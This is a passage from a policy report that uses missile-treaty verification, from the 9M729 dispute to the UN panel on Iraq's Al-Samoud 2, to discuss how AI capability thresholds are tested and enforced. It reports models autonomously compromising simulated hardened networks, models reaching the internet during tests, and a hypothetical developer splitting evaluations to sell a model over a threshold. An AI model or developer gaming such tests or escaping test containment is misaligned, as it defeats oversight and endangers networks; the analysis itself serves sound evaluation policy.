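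More evidence appeared in February 2026, when a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post described ten images of debris that Ukrainian law enforcement sources said had come from four western regions. Lewis and analysts at Janes thought the fragments were probably from the 9M729, though Reuters could not verify where or when the pictures were taken. One of the sources said that Russia had fired at least four more of the missiles on 17 February, and others since October. The Ukrainian Air Force's tally for the attack that night, in The Kyiv Independent's *1 killed, 25 injured across Ukraine* (2026), includes four "Iskander-K" cruise missiles and does not list the 9M729 separately. The numbers match if the Air Force counts the 9M729 as an Iskander-K, which is plausible because the missile belongs to the Iskander family.

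The 1,200 km figure comes from Ukraine, which is at war with Russia and has not published the tracking data behind it. Reuters puts Lapaiivka more than 600 km from Russian territory, so a missile with a range of 480 km could not have reached it from Russia. It could have reached Lapaiivka from Belarus, which is much closer, so the evidence still depends on Ukraine having identified the launch point correctly.

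If the Ukrainian figure is right, the missile flew at least two and a half times as far as Russia had said it could and, at Hoffmann's rate of consumption, burned at least 282 kg of fuel. That is more than twice the 118 kg that would have kept it legal, and about 70 percent of what he thought the body could hold. The flight therefore supports his assumption about the tank, at least for the missiles Russia was firing in 2025.

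The strike on Lapaiivka is weaker evidence about the missile that Russia displayed in January 2019. Once the treaty ended that August, Russia was free to fit a larger tank or load more fuel at the factory, and it had six years to do so before the strike. The published fragments do not establish when the missile was made. One carries the serial number 0274, but no public record links that number to a year. Ukrainian specialists dated the assembly of an Oreshnik missile from its wreckage, and a similar finding could show that a 9M729 that flew more than 500 km had left the factory while the treaty was in force.

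Even without such a finding, the simplest explanation is that the missile always had a banned range. The United States reported long flights years before anyone in Ukraine recovered a fragment, and we would expect a flight of 1,200 km if its account were true. Russia had also deployed four battalions of the missile by 2019, according to a press report that Liang cites, so it had older missiles to use. Matveyevsky can be right only if American intelligence mistook another missile for the 9M729 and Russia later gave the 9M729 the range it had denied. This is possible but much less likely.

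After the first reports of combat use, William Alberque of the Pacific Forum, a think tank, said he hoped that certain arms control experts would apologize for trying to undercut the American charge. The combat record suggests that the charge was correct, but it does not show that the critics were wrong to ask for evidence. In January 2019 the public had an official's description of some test flights and a Russian denial, and an answer to Podvig's question about where the flights had taken place would have helped to decide between them. The strikes on Ukraine do not settle that question, because they are not evidence of what Russia launched from the fixed stand before 2015.

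### What each rule would have required as proof

If the treaty had applied its ballistic-missile rule to cruise missiles and counted only the longest tested flight, the United States would have had to prove that a 9M729 had flown at least 500 km and that the flight counted. US sensors may have established the distance beyond doubt. But the long flights came from a fixed launcher, and Russia could have argued that Article VII(11) excluded them because the missile tested was a naval one. To rebut that argument, the United States would have needed evidence of Russia's intent at the time, such as an army contract or a design document. Without it, the longest flight that counted would have been under 500 km, from a mobile launcher, and Russia would have complied with the treaty while knowing that the missile could fly much farther.

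Under the rule the drafters chose, the United States could have proved a breach by showing that a 9M729 of the standard design had flown 500 km or more from any launcher. It could also have proved one by measuring the fuel tank and obtaining reliable figures for the engine's fuel consumption. The measurement would not have had to be precise, since the legal limit was about 118 kg of fuel and Hoffmann's estimate was 407 kg.

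This rule made it harder for Russia to hide a violation, but it would also have made it hard for Russia to prove its innocence if it had complied, because no number of short flights could show that. Russia would have had to let American inspectors choose missiles from its battalions, open them, measure the tanks and perhaps watch the engine run on a test stand. Few governments would allow that for a new weapon. A rule based on achievable performance therefore needs inspection rights from the beginning. A state already accused of cheating is unlikely to grant them, and its accuser is unlikely to trust an inspection the accused state has arranged.

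A company could divide its AI tests in a similar way. Suppose the threshold is a score of 60 and the rule exempts models used only for internal research. The company tests a research model with good tools, and it scores 72. The company then tests the same model as a product, with few tools, and it scores 48. If only the second result counts, the company can sell a model it knows is over the threshold. Drafters could prevent this by counting every result obtained with the same weights, whatever the purpose of the test, and by giving auditors access to the company's research records as well as its product evaluations.

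## Whether outside experts can settle what a missile can do: Iraq's Al-Samoud 2

In February 2003 a panel of experts from six countries met for two days and ruled on the range of an Iraqi ballistic missile, the Al-Samoud 2, something no neutral body ever did for the 9M729. Iraq disputed that the missile exceeded the range limit but began destroying its stock less than three weeks later.

### The limit and the inspectors

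The UN Security Council set the limit in Resolution 687 of April 1991, part of the ceasefire after the Gulf War. Iraq had to give up all ballistic missiles with a range of more than 150 km, along with their main parts and the plants that made or repaired them, but it could keep and develop shorter-range missiles. Later in 1991, the Council approved a monitoring plan that contained an achievable-performance rule. According to UNMOVIC's *Examples of lessons learned* (2005), the plan extended the ban to any delivery system "capable of" more than 150 km, "regardless of payload".

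Read literally, the rule would have banned almost any missile that came close to 150 km with its usual warhead, because a lighter warhead would have taken it past the limit. The inspectors don't seem to have applied it that way, since UNMOVIC describes working out the range of a finished missile with "a known standard payload".

UNMOVIC, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission, was the second body to enforce these rules. The first, UNSCOM, worked in Iraq from 1991 until its inspectors left in December 1998. UNSCOM found a range limit hard to apply to a missile still in development, because engineers could later change the fuel load, the payload or when the engine shut off, so it added limits that an inspector could check directly. In 1994 it told Iraq to keep the body of one liquid-fuelled missile under 600 mm in diameter, and in 1997 it banned using parts from the SA-2,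 a Soviet-designed anti-aircraft missile, in missiles aimed at ground targets. Iraq never formally accepted these limits but did not produce missiles that broke them while inspectors were in the country.

After the inspectors left, Iraq developed the Al-Samoud 2, which had an SA-2 engine and a diameter of 760 mm, up from 500 mm in the earlier Al-Samoud. According to a Washington Institute analysis, the wider body could hold 2.3 times as much propellant, because capacity for a given length grows with the square of the diameter. In ground tests of the engine, Iraq typically loaded about 975 litres of propellant for the new missile, compared with 570 litres in the first dozen tests for the old one.

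UNMOVIC's inspectors arrived in November 2002 with the power to enter any site without notice, and Iraq had to declare all its missile work. By the end of February they had carried out more than 550 inspections, according to UNMOVIC's *The Results In Terms Of Disarmament Have Been Very Limited So Far* (2003). They also had the right to interview people in private, but none of the 28 people they asked agreed at first, though three later did.

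### Flights of 183 km and 161 km

In its December 2002 declaration, Iraq reported that two new missiles, the Al-Samoud 2 and the solid-fuel Al-Fatah, had exceeded the range limit in tests. Hans Blix, the Swedish diplomat who led UNMOVIC, told the Security Council on 27 January 2003 that the longest flights were 183 km for the Al-Samoud 2 and 161 km for the Al-Fatah (*An Update on Inspection*, 2003). According to Aita's *Iraqi Missiles Reported to Exceed U.N. Limits*, Blix had told diplomats that the Al-Samoud 2 exceeded the limit in 13 of 40 tests and the Al-Fatah in 8 of 33.

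The figure of 40 may include flights of the earlier Al-Samoud. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for weapons after the invasion, estimated that Iraq had used at most 27 Al-Samoud 2 missiles in tests of all kinds. Its findings appear in the CIA's *Liquid-Propellant Missile Developments*.

Under the INF Treaty's rule for ballistic missiles, one flight beyond the limit would have settled each case. Blix instead put off a conclusion until his experts had done more technical work, though he said the missiles might well be "prima facie cases of proscribed systems" and asked Iraq to stop flying them.

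Iraq argued that both missiles were still in development and that the final versions would fly less than 150 km. Blix noted that Iraq had already supplied some of each to its army. Still, a finished missile can have a shorter range than its prototypes if it carries a heavier warhead or extra equipment. This was plausible for the Al-Fatah, which did not yet have a working guidance system.

Iraq could also have shortened the Al-Samoud 2's flights by shutting the engine down sooner, since it had fitted the engine with a shut-off system. A rough calculation suggests that a small reduction in speed would have been enough. Ignoring air resistance and the distance covered while the engine runs, a missile fired at the best angle needs a speed of about 1,213 m per second to fly 150 km and about 1,340 m per second to fly 183 km, a difference of 127 m per second.

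The Iraq Survey Group's figures for the earlier Al-Samoud give a thrust of 3.5 tonnes and a weight of about 610 kg once the propellant is nearly gone. At that point, the missile gains roughly 50 m per second every second, so stopping the engine less than three seconds early would reduce its final speed by 127 m per second. The larger Al-Samoud 2 would have gained speed more slowly, but its engine would still have needed to stop only a few seconds early for the same reduction. That engine ran for 74 to 85 seconds in most of the successful ground tests with recorded times. Iraq could have promised an early shut-off in good faith and then reversed it in a war by changing a setting.

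### What the panel decided

The panel met at UN headquarters in New York on 10 and 11 February. China, France, Germany, Ukraine, the United Kingdom and the United States each nominated experts, and Russia's nominee could not attend. *Text of Chief U.N. Inspector's Letter* (Blix, 2003) lists the information available to the panel: background from UNMOVIC's staff, information Iraq had presented in Baghdad on 26 January and 10 February, and four computer simulations of the missiles' ranges. Experts from four countries had run the simulations separately, all using data Iraq had declared.

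Such a simulation normally starts from the missile's weight, shape, thrust and rate of propellant use. It calculates the forces on the missile at one moment, works out its speed and position a fraction of a second later, and repeats this until the missile lands. Unlike the rough calculation above, it can therefore allow for the missile getting lighter as it burns propellant and the air getting thinner as it climbs. Neither Blix's letter nor UNMOVIC's quarterly report gives the distances the four simulations produced, so it is unclear how closely they agreed.

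The panel concluded unanimously that both declared variants of the Al-Samoud 2 could exceed 150 km. UNMOVIC's quarterly report calls them "inherently capable" of doing so, and UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003) specifies that the finding concerned the missile "as deployed". The experts therefore did not have to predict how Iraq might later modify the missile. UNMOVIC's *The development of Iraq's missile capabilities* shows that this would have been much harder, because Iraq might have fitted longer tanks, put two engines side by side in the wider body or added a booster stage. Inspectors looked for such projects and found no direct evidence of any.

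The experts reached no verdict on the Al-Fatah because they first needed Iraq to clarify its data, and UNMOVIC ran out of time to obtain the clarification. In September 2004 the Iraq Survey Group judged that the Al-Fatah had also been a banned missile, but by then Iraq had fired more than a dozen in the war, according to UNMOVIC's *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006).

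An achievable-performance rule is usually stricter than a tested-performance rule, but here it was more lenient. A tested-performance rule would have banned the Al-Fatah the first time it flew more than 150 km, but Iraq kept the missile because the panel could not complete its assessment. Drafters could avoid this by treating a recorded flight over the limit as proof of a violation unless the owner shows that the finished missile cannot fly that far. The owner would then have a reason to supply the missing data quickly.

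### Why Iraq complied, and what remained

On 21 February, Blix ordered Iraq to destroy every Al-Samoud 2, along with its warheads, engines, production equipment and software. In a March speech published by the Acronym Institute, Blix told the Council that Iraq had tried to persuade UNMOVIC that the missile was within the limit. Iraq nevertheless accepted the order and began destroying the missiles on 1 March.

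The panel could reach its verdict quickly because Iraq had supplied most of the evidence. Blix (2003) said in *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003* that the finding was "based on the data provided by Iraq". A government that wanted to hide a missile's range would have declared less thrust or smaller tanks, and four simulations using the same false figures would all have been wrong.

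Inspectors had ways to catch such a lie. They visited the factory that assembled the missile, tagged missiles and engines, and watched Iraqi engineers run an engine on a test stand on 27 January, as Fox News reported. The engine also came from a foreign missile, so Iraq was not alone in knowing how it performed.

UNMOVIC gave Iraq no seat on the panel and no power to block its conclusions. The panel's mix of nationalities also made it harder to dismiss the finding as an American one. Russia's absence from the panel was a weakness. RFE/RL (2003) reported that Russian deputy foreign minister Yurii Fedotov agreed the range was over the limit but said the matter needed further study. UNMOVIC could act without Russia's agreement because the Council had already given it the power to decide which missiles were banned and have them destroyed.

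That power came from Iraq's defeat in 1991. Iraq was also under sanctions, and American troops were gathering in Kuwait while the panel met. It is hard to say how much Iraq complied because of the panel's authority and how much because of the threat of invasion. No standing international body has similar powers over missiles. In *Verifying Iran's Missile Arsenal*, Freilich (2026) notes that no binding international instruments exist for checking Iran's missiles and suggests combining declarations, intrusive inspections and production controls with "a credible enforcement framework". Iran would have to accept such a framework, or other states would have to impose it.

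The verdict did not prevent the war, which cut short the destruction of the missiles. UNMOVIC withdrew its staff on 18 March 2003, the day before the fighting began. Inspectors had supervised the destruction of 72 of the 97 Al-Samoud 2 missiles Iraq had declared, leaving 25 missiles and 326 engines. One source told the Iraq Survey Group that Iraq assembled about four more missiles from leftover parts after the inspectors had gone. The group also reported that Iraq fired five Al-Samoud 2 missiles during the war.

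### A panel to judge an AI model

A panel judging what an AI model can achieve could have better evidence than the experts in New York, who had to calculate the range from another party's figures. If the developer gave it full access, the panel could run the model itself, as many times as its budget allowed, with the refusals and filters removed. It would first have to check that the weights matched those of the model the company sells or uses internally. UNMOVIC's *An improved missile verification system* (2007) similarly states that tests give the most reliable information about a missile's performance, but that inspectors have to verify the configuration being tested. The panel would also need the company's test records, which might contain a method that the panel's members would not think of.

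Agreement among the experts would be weaker evidence about an AI model than about a missile, however. Teams simulating a rocket all apply the same physics, so if four of them have accurate data and get similar answers, those answers are probably right. Teams testing an AI model each have to search for the best way to use it, and all four may miss the same technique. But if even one team gets the model to break into a secure network, the model can do it, whatever the others found. A panel could therefore be confident in a finding that a model is over a threshold, but should treat a finding that it is under as provisional.

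The panel's authority would depend on who set it up. A national government could make the panel's approval a condition of selling a model and require developers in that country to hand over whatever the panel asked for. Internationally, neither the leaders who signed the September 2026 call for control of frontier AI nor the signatories of the Paris declaration have agreed to accept an outside panel's ruling. The United States and China are not in the position Iraq was in, so they would have to agree in advance to open their developers' models to a panel and to act on its findings.

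They would also have to agree on what happens while the panel is undecided. Iraq's army kept its Al-Fatah missiles while UNMOVIC waited for data, and an AI company could keep selling a model while its answers to the panel were incomplete. The rule could prevent this by suspending sales until the panel has the information it needs, and then giving the panel a deadline to decide.

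## How far AI test results move with the effort put into testing

A regulator may add an allowance to a model's recorded score to cover what better testers might have found. Researchers can estimate how large the allowance should be by retesting the same model and changing only how they elicit its capabilities. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, scores rose by anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 30 percentage points, depending on the task, the model and how weak the first test was.

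An earlier paper, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023), estimated how much extra training compute would have produced the same gain as better prompts, tools and light further training. The newer experiments use much stronger models and report ordinary test scores. None of them involves retraining the model, so they don't show how much more someone could gain by downloading published weights and training them further.

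### More computing time and more attempts

Testers usually limit how many tokens a model may use on each task. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) raised this limit far above the usual level in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. Most of them work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Every model had the same simple supporting software and could submit up to 999 answers per run. In half of the runs, the model was told whether each answer was right, and in the other half only that the answer had been saved.

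The table shows the average gains in percentage points. The last column compares a model's first answer with the best result it reached by trying again.

| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Larger budget | Gain from larger budget | Gain from repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
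| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The two gains overlap, because repeated answers use tokens from the same budget. The FrontierMath figure is rough because it comes from only 12 tasks, so each task is worth more than 8 points, and because the gain varied widely between models.

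The table shows small gains on the two software benchmarks partly because their starting budgets are already large. The Decoder, reporting on the institute's work, gives a gain of about 25 percent on the same two benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. Computing time therefore does matter for software tasks, but the usual test already allows most of what helps. HealthBench's usual budget is small, yet a larger one still adds almost nothing.

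Not every user could obtain the gains from repeated answers, because some could not tell which answer was right. McFadyen and colleagues gave a model credit if any of its answers was right, even if it later replaced that answer with a wrong one. A patient who received ten different medical opinions from a model would not know which to believe. A hacker usually finds out at once whether an attack has worked, so it is reasonable to give credit for any success in cyber tests. Feedback can also help the model. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 25 points when the model learned whether it was right and 9 when it did not.

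Testers can also divide a fixed token budget among several independent runs. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten short runs produced at least one correct answer 61 percent of the time, against 42 percent for one long run with the same total budget. On FrontierMath the difference was less than 3 points, and the three newest models in the comparison did slightly worse with ten short runs. If a rule fixed only the total budget, the way testers divided it could therefore change the result by almost 20 points.

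AI models do much better on cyber tasks when they have larger token budgets. AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, which would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into completely. No model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens. In a set of shorter hacking tasks, about 8 percent were solved only with budgets above 10 million tokens, according to The Decoder. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the testing company Irregular, also concludes that evaluators need large budgets to understand what recent models can do.

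McFadyen and colleagues also measured whether a score was still rising when the budget ran out. They calculated

g = (score at the full budget − score at half the budget) / log₁₀ 2

which gives the gain in points for each tenfold increase in the budget, if the score keeps rising at the same rate. Suppose a model scores 52 with half the budget and 55 with all of it. Then g is about 10. If the threshold is 60, the model needs another 5 points, which would take roughly 3.2 times the budget. The score might level off before then, but this calculation gives a regulator a better basis for an allowance than a guess does. On the shorter hacking tasks, all ten models the institute tested were still improving by more than 1 point per tenfold increase when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens.

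The error may also grow as models improve. In the same experiments, newer models usually made better use of large budgets, solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. Tests run on a budget that was adequate for last year's model can therefore understate the abilities of this year's model by a wider margin.

### Changing the software around the model

A scaffold is the software around a model that may give it tools, split a task into steps or prompt it to check its results. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) compares two scaffolds for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The model solved about 33 percent with a simple scaffold and 62.2 percent with the best public one. Scaffolds that do best on this benchmark often include advice specific to it, such as prompts to isolate the bug and write test cases, so some of the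 gain might not carry over to other work. But an attacker focused on one kind of target would presumably tailor a scaffold to it too.

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran a more controlled comparison on newer models. Starace gave five models three attempts at each of 139 tasks from GAIA, a set of general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. The models attempted every task under each of three scaffolds. The simplest scaffold let the model alternate between planning and acting, another made it write a complete plan first, and the third divided the work among a planner, an actor and a reviewer.

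The largest difference between the best and worst scaffold was 28 points, for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder tasks. That figure excludes runs affected by a software fault, which mostly hit the two more elaborate scaffolds; counting those runs as failures reduces the difference to 14 points. For GPT-5.5 the difference was only 6 points. These differences probably overstate the scaffold's effect somewhat, because the simplest scaffold had a different web tool from the others, and noise alone would create a gap between the best and worst of three scores even if the scaffolds were equally good.

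The results did not support Starace's prediction that scaffolds would matter less for more capable models. Among Anthropic's models, the most capable gained the most from elaborate scaffolds on the harder tasks. A regulator therefore can't assume that the allowance will shrink as models improve. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI testing, cites a finding by the testing organisation METR that on some tasks elicitation made more difference than changing the model version.

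*Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) describes findings from September 2026 by Booz Allen, an American consultancy. The firm gave each of 18 models its own computer and had it attack a defended network with no supporting software. Only Claude Mythos completed the attack. The firm then gave the model ranked 15th an attack harness, a scaffold built for hacking, and that model matched the leader.

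Booz Allen's *Cyber Weapon Index* (2026) describes its ranking as a measure of "demonstrated cyber performance under consistent test conditions", which is purely tested performance. The firm itself warned against relying on this measure, writing that testing models in isolation "materially understates the risk" (Booz Allen, 2026). It sells cybersecurity services, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise the danger, but its own result supports the warning.

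Starace also cites a study by Ndzomga, covering 33 scaffolds and eight benchmarks, in which changing the scaffold made scores hard to predict but left the order of the models fairly stable. This is compatible with Booz Allen's result, because the published comparison was between a low-ranked model with the harness and the leader, Claude Mythos, without one. If all 18 models had used the harness, Claude Mythos might well have stayed ahead. A stable order helps someone choose a model, but a threshold depends on the score itself, which is hard to predict when the scaffold changes.

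### How test conditions qualify a result

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports a test of two OpenAI models on Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated network, which imitates a company doing sensitive research. Unlike The Last Ones, it has no deliberately planted way in. AISI told the models to gain administrative control of the research systems by recovering the main administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password, and gave them no further guidance.

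GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated fault stopped its twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A model with a true success rate below about 78 percent would have less than a 5 percent chance of 12 successes in a row, so the result shows that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeds reliably under these conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are weaker evidence of what it can do, because it might succeed with a better scaffold.

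The token budget mattered here too. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives the median for GPT-6.2 Astra as 73.1 million tokens, 15.4 hours and $168. At least half of its runs therefore used more than 50 million tokens and would have counted as failures under a 50-million-token limit. A regulator could hardly argue that a criminal couldn't afford the larger budget at $168 a run.

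Some conditions made the attack easier than it would be in a real company. The network's computers had automatic protection, but no person or AI system was watching for intruders and responding to them. Active defenders could make a large difference, because they would have had many hours to notice the attack (GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours). The testers had also turned off several Windows security features that did not work well in the simulation. One of these, Credential Guard, protects login secrets, which may have mattered because the goal was to obtain one.

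An error in the router's configuration also let the models disguise their traffic as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected servers without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The test is therefore good evidence about the later stages of an attack but weaker evidence about getting in from outside.

The institute had also disabled the models' safeguards, which is appropriate for a threshold meant to show which models need safeguards. The result would be misleading only if someone took it as a measure of what ordinary users can do with the public version.

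Zorz reports that the institute thought a better scaffold, a larger budget or human guidance could also improve the results. It is unclear whether an ordinary company network would be easier or harder to attack than this one. Zero Energy had no careless employees to deceive and no neglected old systems, but it also lacked the cloud services that most companies now rely on for logins and security.

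OpenAI had already rated Astra "Critical" for cyberattack, the top level in the company's policy. The test supports that rating, because ratings under the policy depend on what a model can do, and the models got through a hardened network on their own. The test is much less useful for predicting how often such attacks would succeed against companies with alert security teams.

Making the conditions more realistic can also make the test dangerous. OpenAI describes incidents in two sets of outside cyber tests involving its models. In one, the UK institute had deliberately left internet access on so that models could find their own tools, as a real attacker would. In the other, Irregular had meant to keep the models offline, but a setup error let them reach the internet. A rule that requires testers to match a real attacker's resources must therefore also cover containment.

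### When models outgrow the tests

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. This works only if the test includes enough tasks that the model fails. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by METR's Ajeya Cotra (2026), explains that the test had few such tasks left for Claude Opus 4.6. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. A threshold of 40 hours would have been well above the best estimate, but the data could not have ruled out that the model was above the threshold.

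The UK's AISI ran into a similar limit with its shorter cyber tasks, the longest of which takes a person 12 hours. It found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded on the longest tasks nearly every time, even with only 2.5 million tokens each. AISI keeps this low token cap so that it can compare models over time. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* quotes its explanation that without the cap, time horizons "become impossible to calculate". This is a sensible way to follow a trend, but it deliberately restricts the models' performance, so a regulator who compared the resulting figure with a threshold would underestimate what the models can do.

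An obvious remedy is to use longer tasks, and METR tried this in its report of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than its original ones. But such tasks are expensive to prepare, because skilled people must spend days on each one to establish how long it takes. Cotra notes that METR had often estimated the human times for its longest tasks instead of measuring them.

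METR also added tasks that require judgement, which are harder to score. Newsroom America reports that in one of these tasks, models had to design new AI tests, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

It is hard to tell whether such failures come from the model or from the way it was elicited. With a hacking task, testers can run a hundred attempts overnight and let a program count the successes. If staff have to read and judge every answer, they can get through far fewer attempts, and they learn more slowly which prompts and scaffolds help. The allowance for untested ability should therefore probably be larger for tasks that people have to grade, although there is less evidence for deciding how large.

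### How companies word their thresholds

Nine of the twelve company safety policies that METR reviewed in 2025 contained capability thresholds. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes three leading companies' cyber thresholds as of July 2026, which differ in what they count.

OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two levels, High and the more severe Critical. A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for example by automating complete attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". It reaches Critical if, with tools but without human help, it "can identify and develop functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in many well-protected critical systems. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw unknown to the software's maker. A model also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of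 attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

The threshold is an achievable-performance rule, since a model can qualify before anyone has seen it do these things. It allows for tools but doesn't set the number of attempts or the amount of money spent. Elsewhere in the April 2025 framework, OpenAI fills part of this gap by aiming to approximate what the adversaries it has in mind could get from a model, using the best available scaffolds and a version that rarely refuses.

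OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra shows how a rule based on achievable performance works before the evidence is complete. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, dated 18 August 2026, reported preliminary evidence that Astra "may meet" the Critical threshold. Two weeks later, after further evaluations, *Path to Astra* concluded that the model did meet it "with the right tools and access". Under a tested-performance rule, the preliminary evidence would have had no effect until a test produced the required result. OpenAI was free to treat it as a warning, and by then it was already strengthening its monitoring and security.

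The wording may change. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework in August, after Astra had come close to the Critical threshold. The revision could correct faults in the rule, but it could also relax the rule just as it started to constrain the company.

Google DeepMind's threshold, in a policy from September 2025, depends on consequences. A model reaches it by giving enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Anterola and colleagues express expected harm as

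E = N × P × h

where N is the number of attacks attempted in a year, P the chance that each succeeds and h the average harm from a success. If an attack has several stages, P is the product of the chances of completing each one, given that the earlier stages have succeeded.

A modest gain from elicitation can have a large effect on harm because the chances of success at each stage of an attack multiply. Suppose criminals attempt 1,000 five-stage attacks a year, and each success does $1 million of damage. Without AI, they have a 50 percent chance at each stage, so about 31 attacks succeed. A model with a basic scaffold raises the chance to 60 percent per stage, so about 78 succeed, causing $47 million more harm than without AI. A better scaffold for the same model raises the chance to 70 percent, so about 168 succeed and the added harm nearly triples to $137 million.

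Google DeepMind's rule is also about achievable performance, but it takes more into account than OpenAI's, because the result depends on attackers, defences and how the company releases the model. A model may fall below the threshold if only a few vetted customers can use it, but could exceed the threshold if the company publishes its weights. This is an advantage if the aim is to limit harm, but it makes the rule harder for an outsider to check. Anterola and colleagues cite an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. With the present total so uncertain, a company and its auditor could easily disagree about how much one model would add.

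Anterola and colleagues point out that a model might meet OpenAI's High threshold without meeting Google DeepMind's. They propose a common minimum based on expected harm and a shared way of measuring it. However, the success rates and attack volumes in their cyber calculation are their own illustrative assumptions, and they found too little evidence to propose a number for biological weapons.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, adopted in February 2026, had no cyber threshold. Version 2.2 had described the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks" as a possible serious risk but left the exact threshold for later, and version 3.0 dropped the category. Anthropic still tests its models for cyber ability, but no result commits it to add safeguards under version 3.0. For the dangers that did have thresholds under version 2.2, testers were to consider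 what a realistic attacker could add through scaffolds, further training and expert prompting.

### What the law adds

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks. Stelling and colleagues explain that a company can show compliance by signing the Act's Code of Practice, which requires it to give the EU's AI Office a safety policy that meets set criteria. The Code lets companies define their own risk levels, but its July 2025 text is fairly demanding about elicitation. Signatories undertake to use state-of-the-art methods and to match what realistic misusers could do with the model, for instance by adjusting its tools and computing time or by training it further.

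The Code therefore mixes the two kinds of rule. The company has to produce test results, but the tests have to approach what a particular kind of attacker could achieve. How strict this requirement is depends on which attackers the company considers realistic.

California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish safety policies, which must also cover models they use only internally. The law targets catastrophic risks, defined as those that could contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. It leaves each developer to decide how to set its thresholds and how to test for them. Stelling and colleagues note that it also remains unclear what counts as a violation of a developer's own policy.

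| Text | What counts | Provision on elicitation | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Critical level (April 2025) | What a model "can" do, with tools | Approximates the expected adversary; no fixed budget | Achievable performance |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Harm added by the model | None in the threshold itself | Achievable performance, extended to consequences |
| Anthropic (February 2026) | No cyber threshold | Not applicable | Neither |
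| EU Code of Practice (July 2025) | Levels the company defines | Must match realistic misusers | Mixture |
| California SB-53 | Thresholds the company publishes | Left to the company | Whichever the company chooses |

A developer that sells in both California and Europe could not safely use a weaker test for California. If the European test showed that its model was over the published threshold, the company would find it hard to justify ignoring that result in California. The stricter elicitation standard may therefore spread beyond Europe if the AI Office looks closely at how companies test.

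## Where the missile rules fit AI and where they fail

Suppose a rule applies to any AI model that can complete at least 50 percent of a fixed set of hacking tasks. A developer releases a model in January, and with plain prompts it completes 30 percent. In the same week, an auditor tests it under an agreed procedure that specifies the tools, scaffold and token budget, and it completes 48 percent. In July, an outside research group gives the model better tools written since January, and it completes 62 percent with the same weights.

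### One model under three rules

If the highest recorded result counts, as it did for new ballistic missiles under the INF Treaty, the model crosses the threshold in July, when the group records its 62 percent. Anyone who sees the record can tell that the model has crossed, and the developer was not in breach before then. But the drafters must decide whose tests count, because anyone with access to a model can test it, whereas only an army can fly its own missiles. If only the developer's tests count, the group's 62 percent has no effect, and the developer has a reason not to repeat the experiment. If everyone's tests count, a criminal group could still reach 62 percent in April without disclosing it, and the model would stay below the threshold until July.

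If only the result under fixed conditions counts, as in the INF rule for cruise missiles, the model never crosses the threshold and the developer is never in breach. The model scores about 48 percent whenever someone repeats the procedure, and the developer, the auditor and a foreign government with access to the model can all check this. From July, however, users can get more capability from the model than the drafters wanted to allow.

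If the best achievable result counts, as in the MTCR, the date the model crossed the threshold depends on what "achievable" includes. If it includes only existing tools, the model crossed between January and July, when somebody's tools became good enough, and it may be impossible to say exactly when. If it also includes tools that a competent team could have built in January, the model was over the threshold at release. In that case, the developer was in breach for six months without anyone being able to be sure of it, although the 48 percent it had on file was an honest result.

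| What counts | When the model crosses 50 percent | Who could know | Breach before anyone knew? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest recorded result | July | Anyone who sees the record | No |
| Result under fixed conditions | Never | Anyone who can repeat the procedure | No |
| Best result with existing tools | Between January and July | Perhaps nobody until July | Probably |
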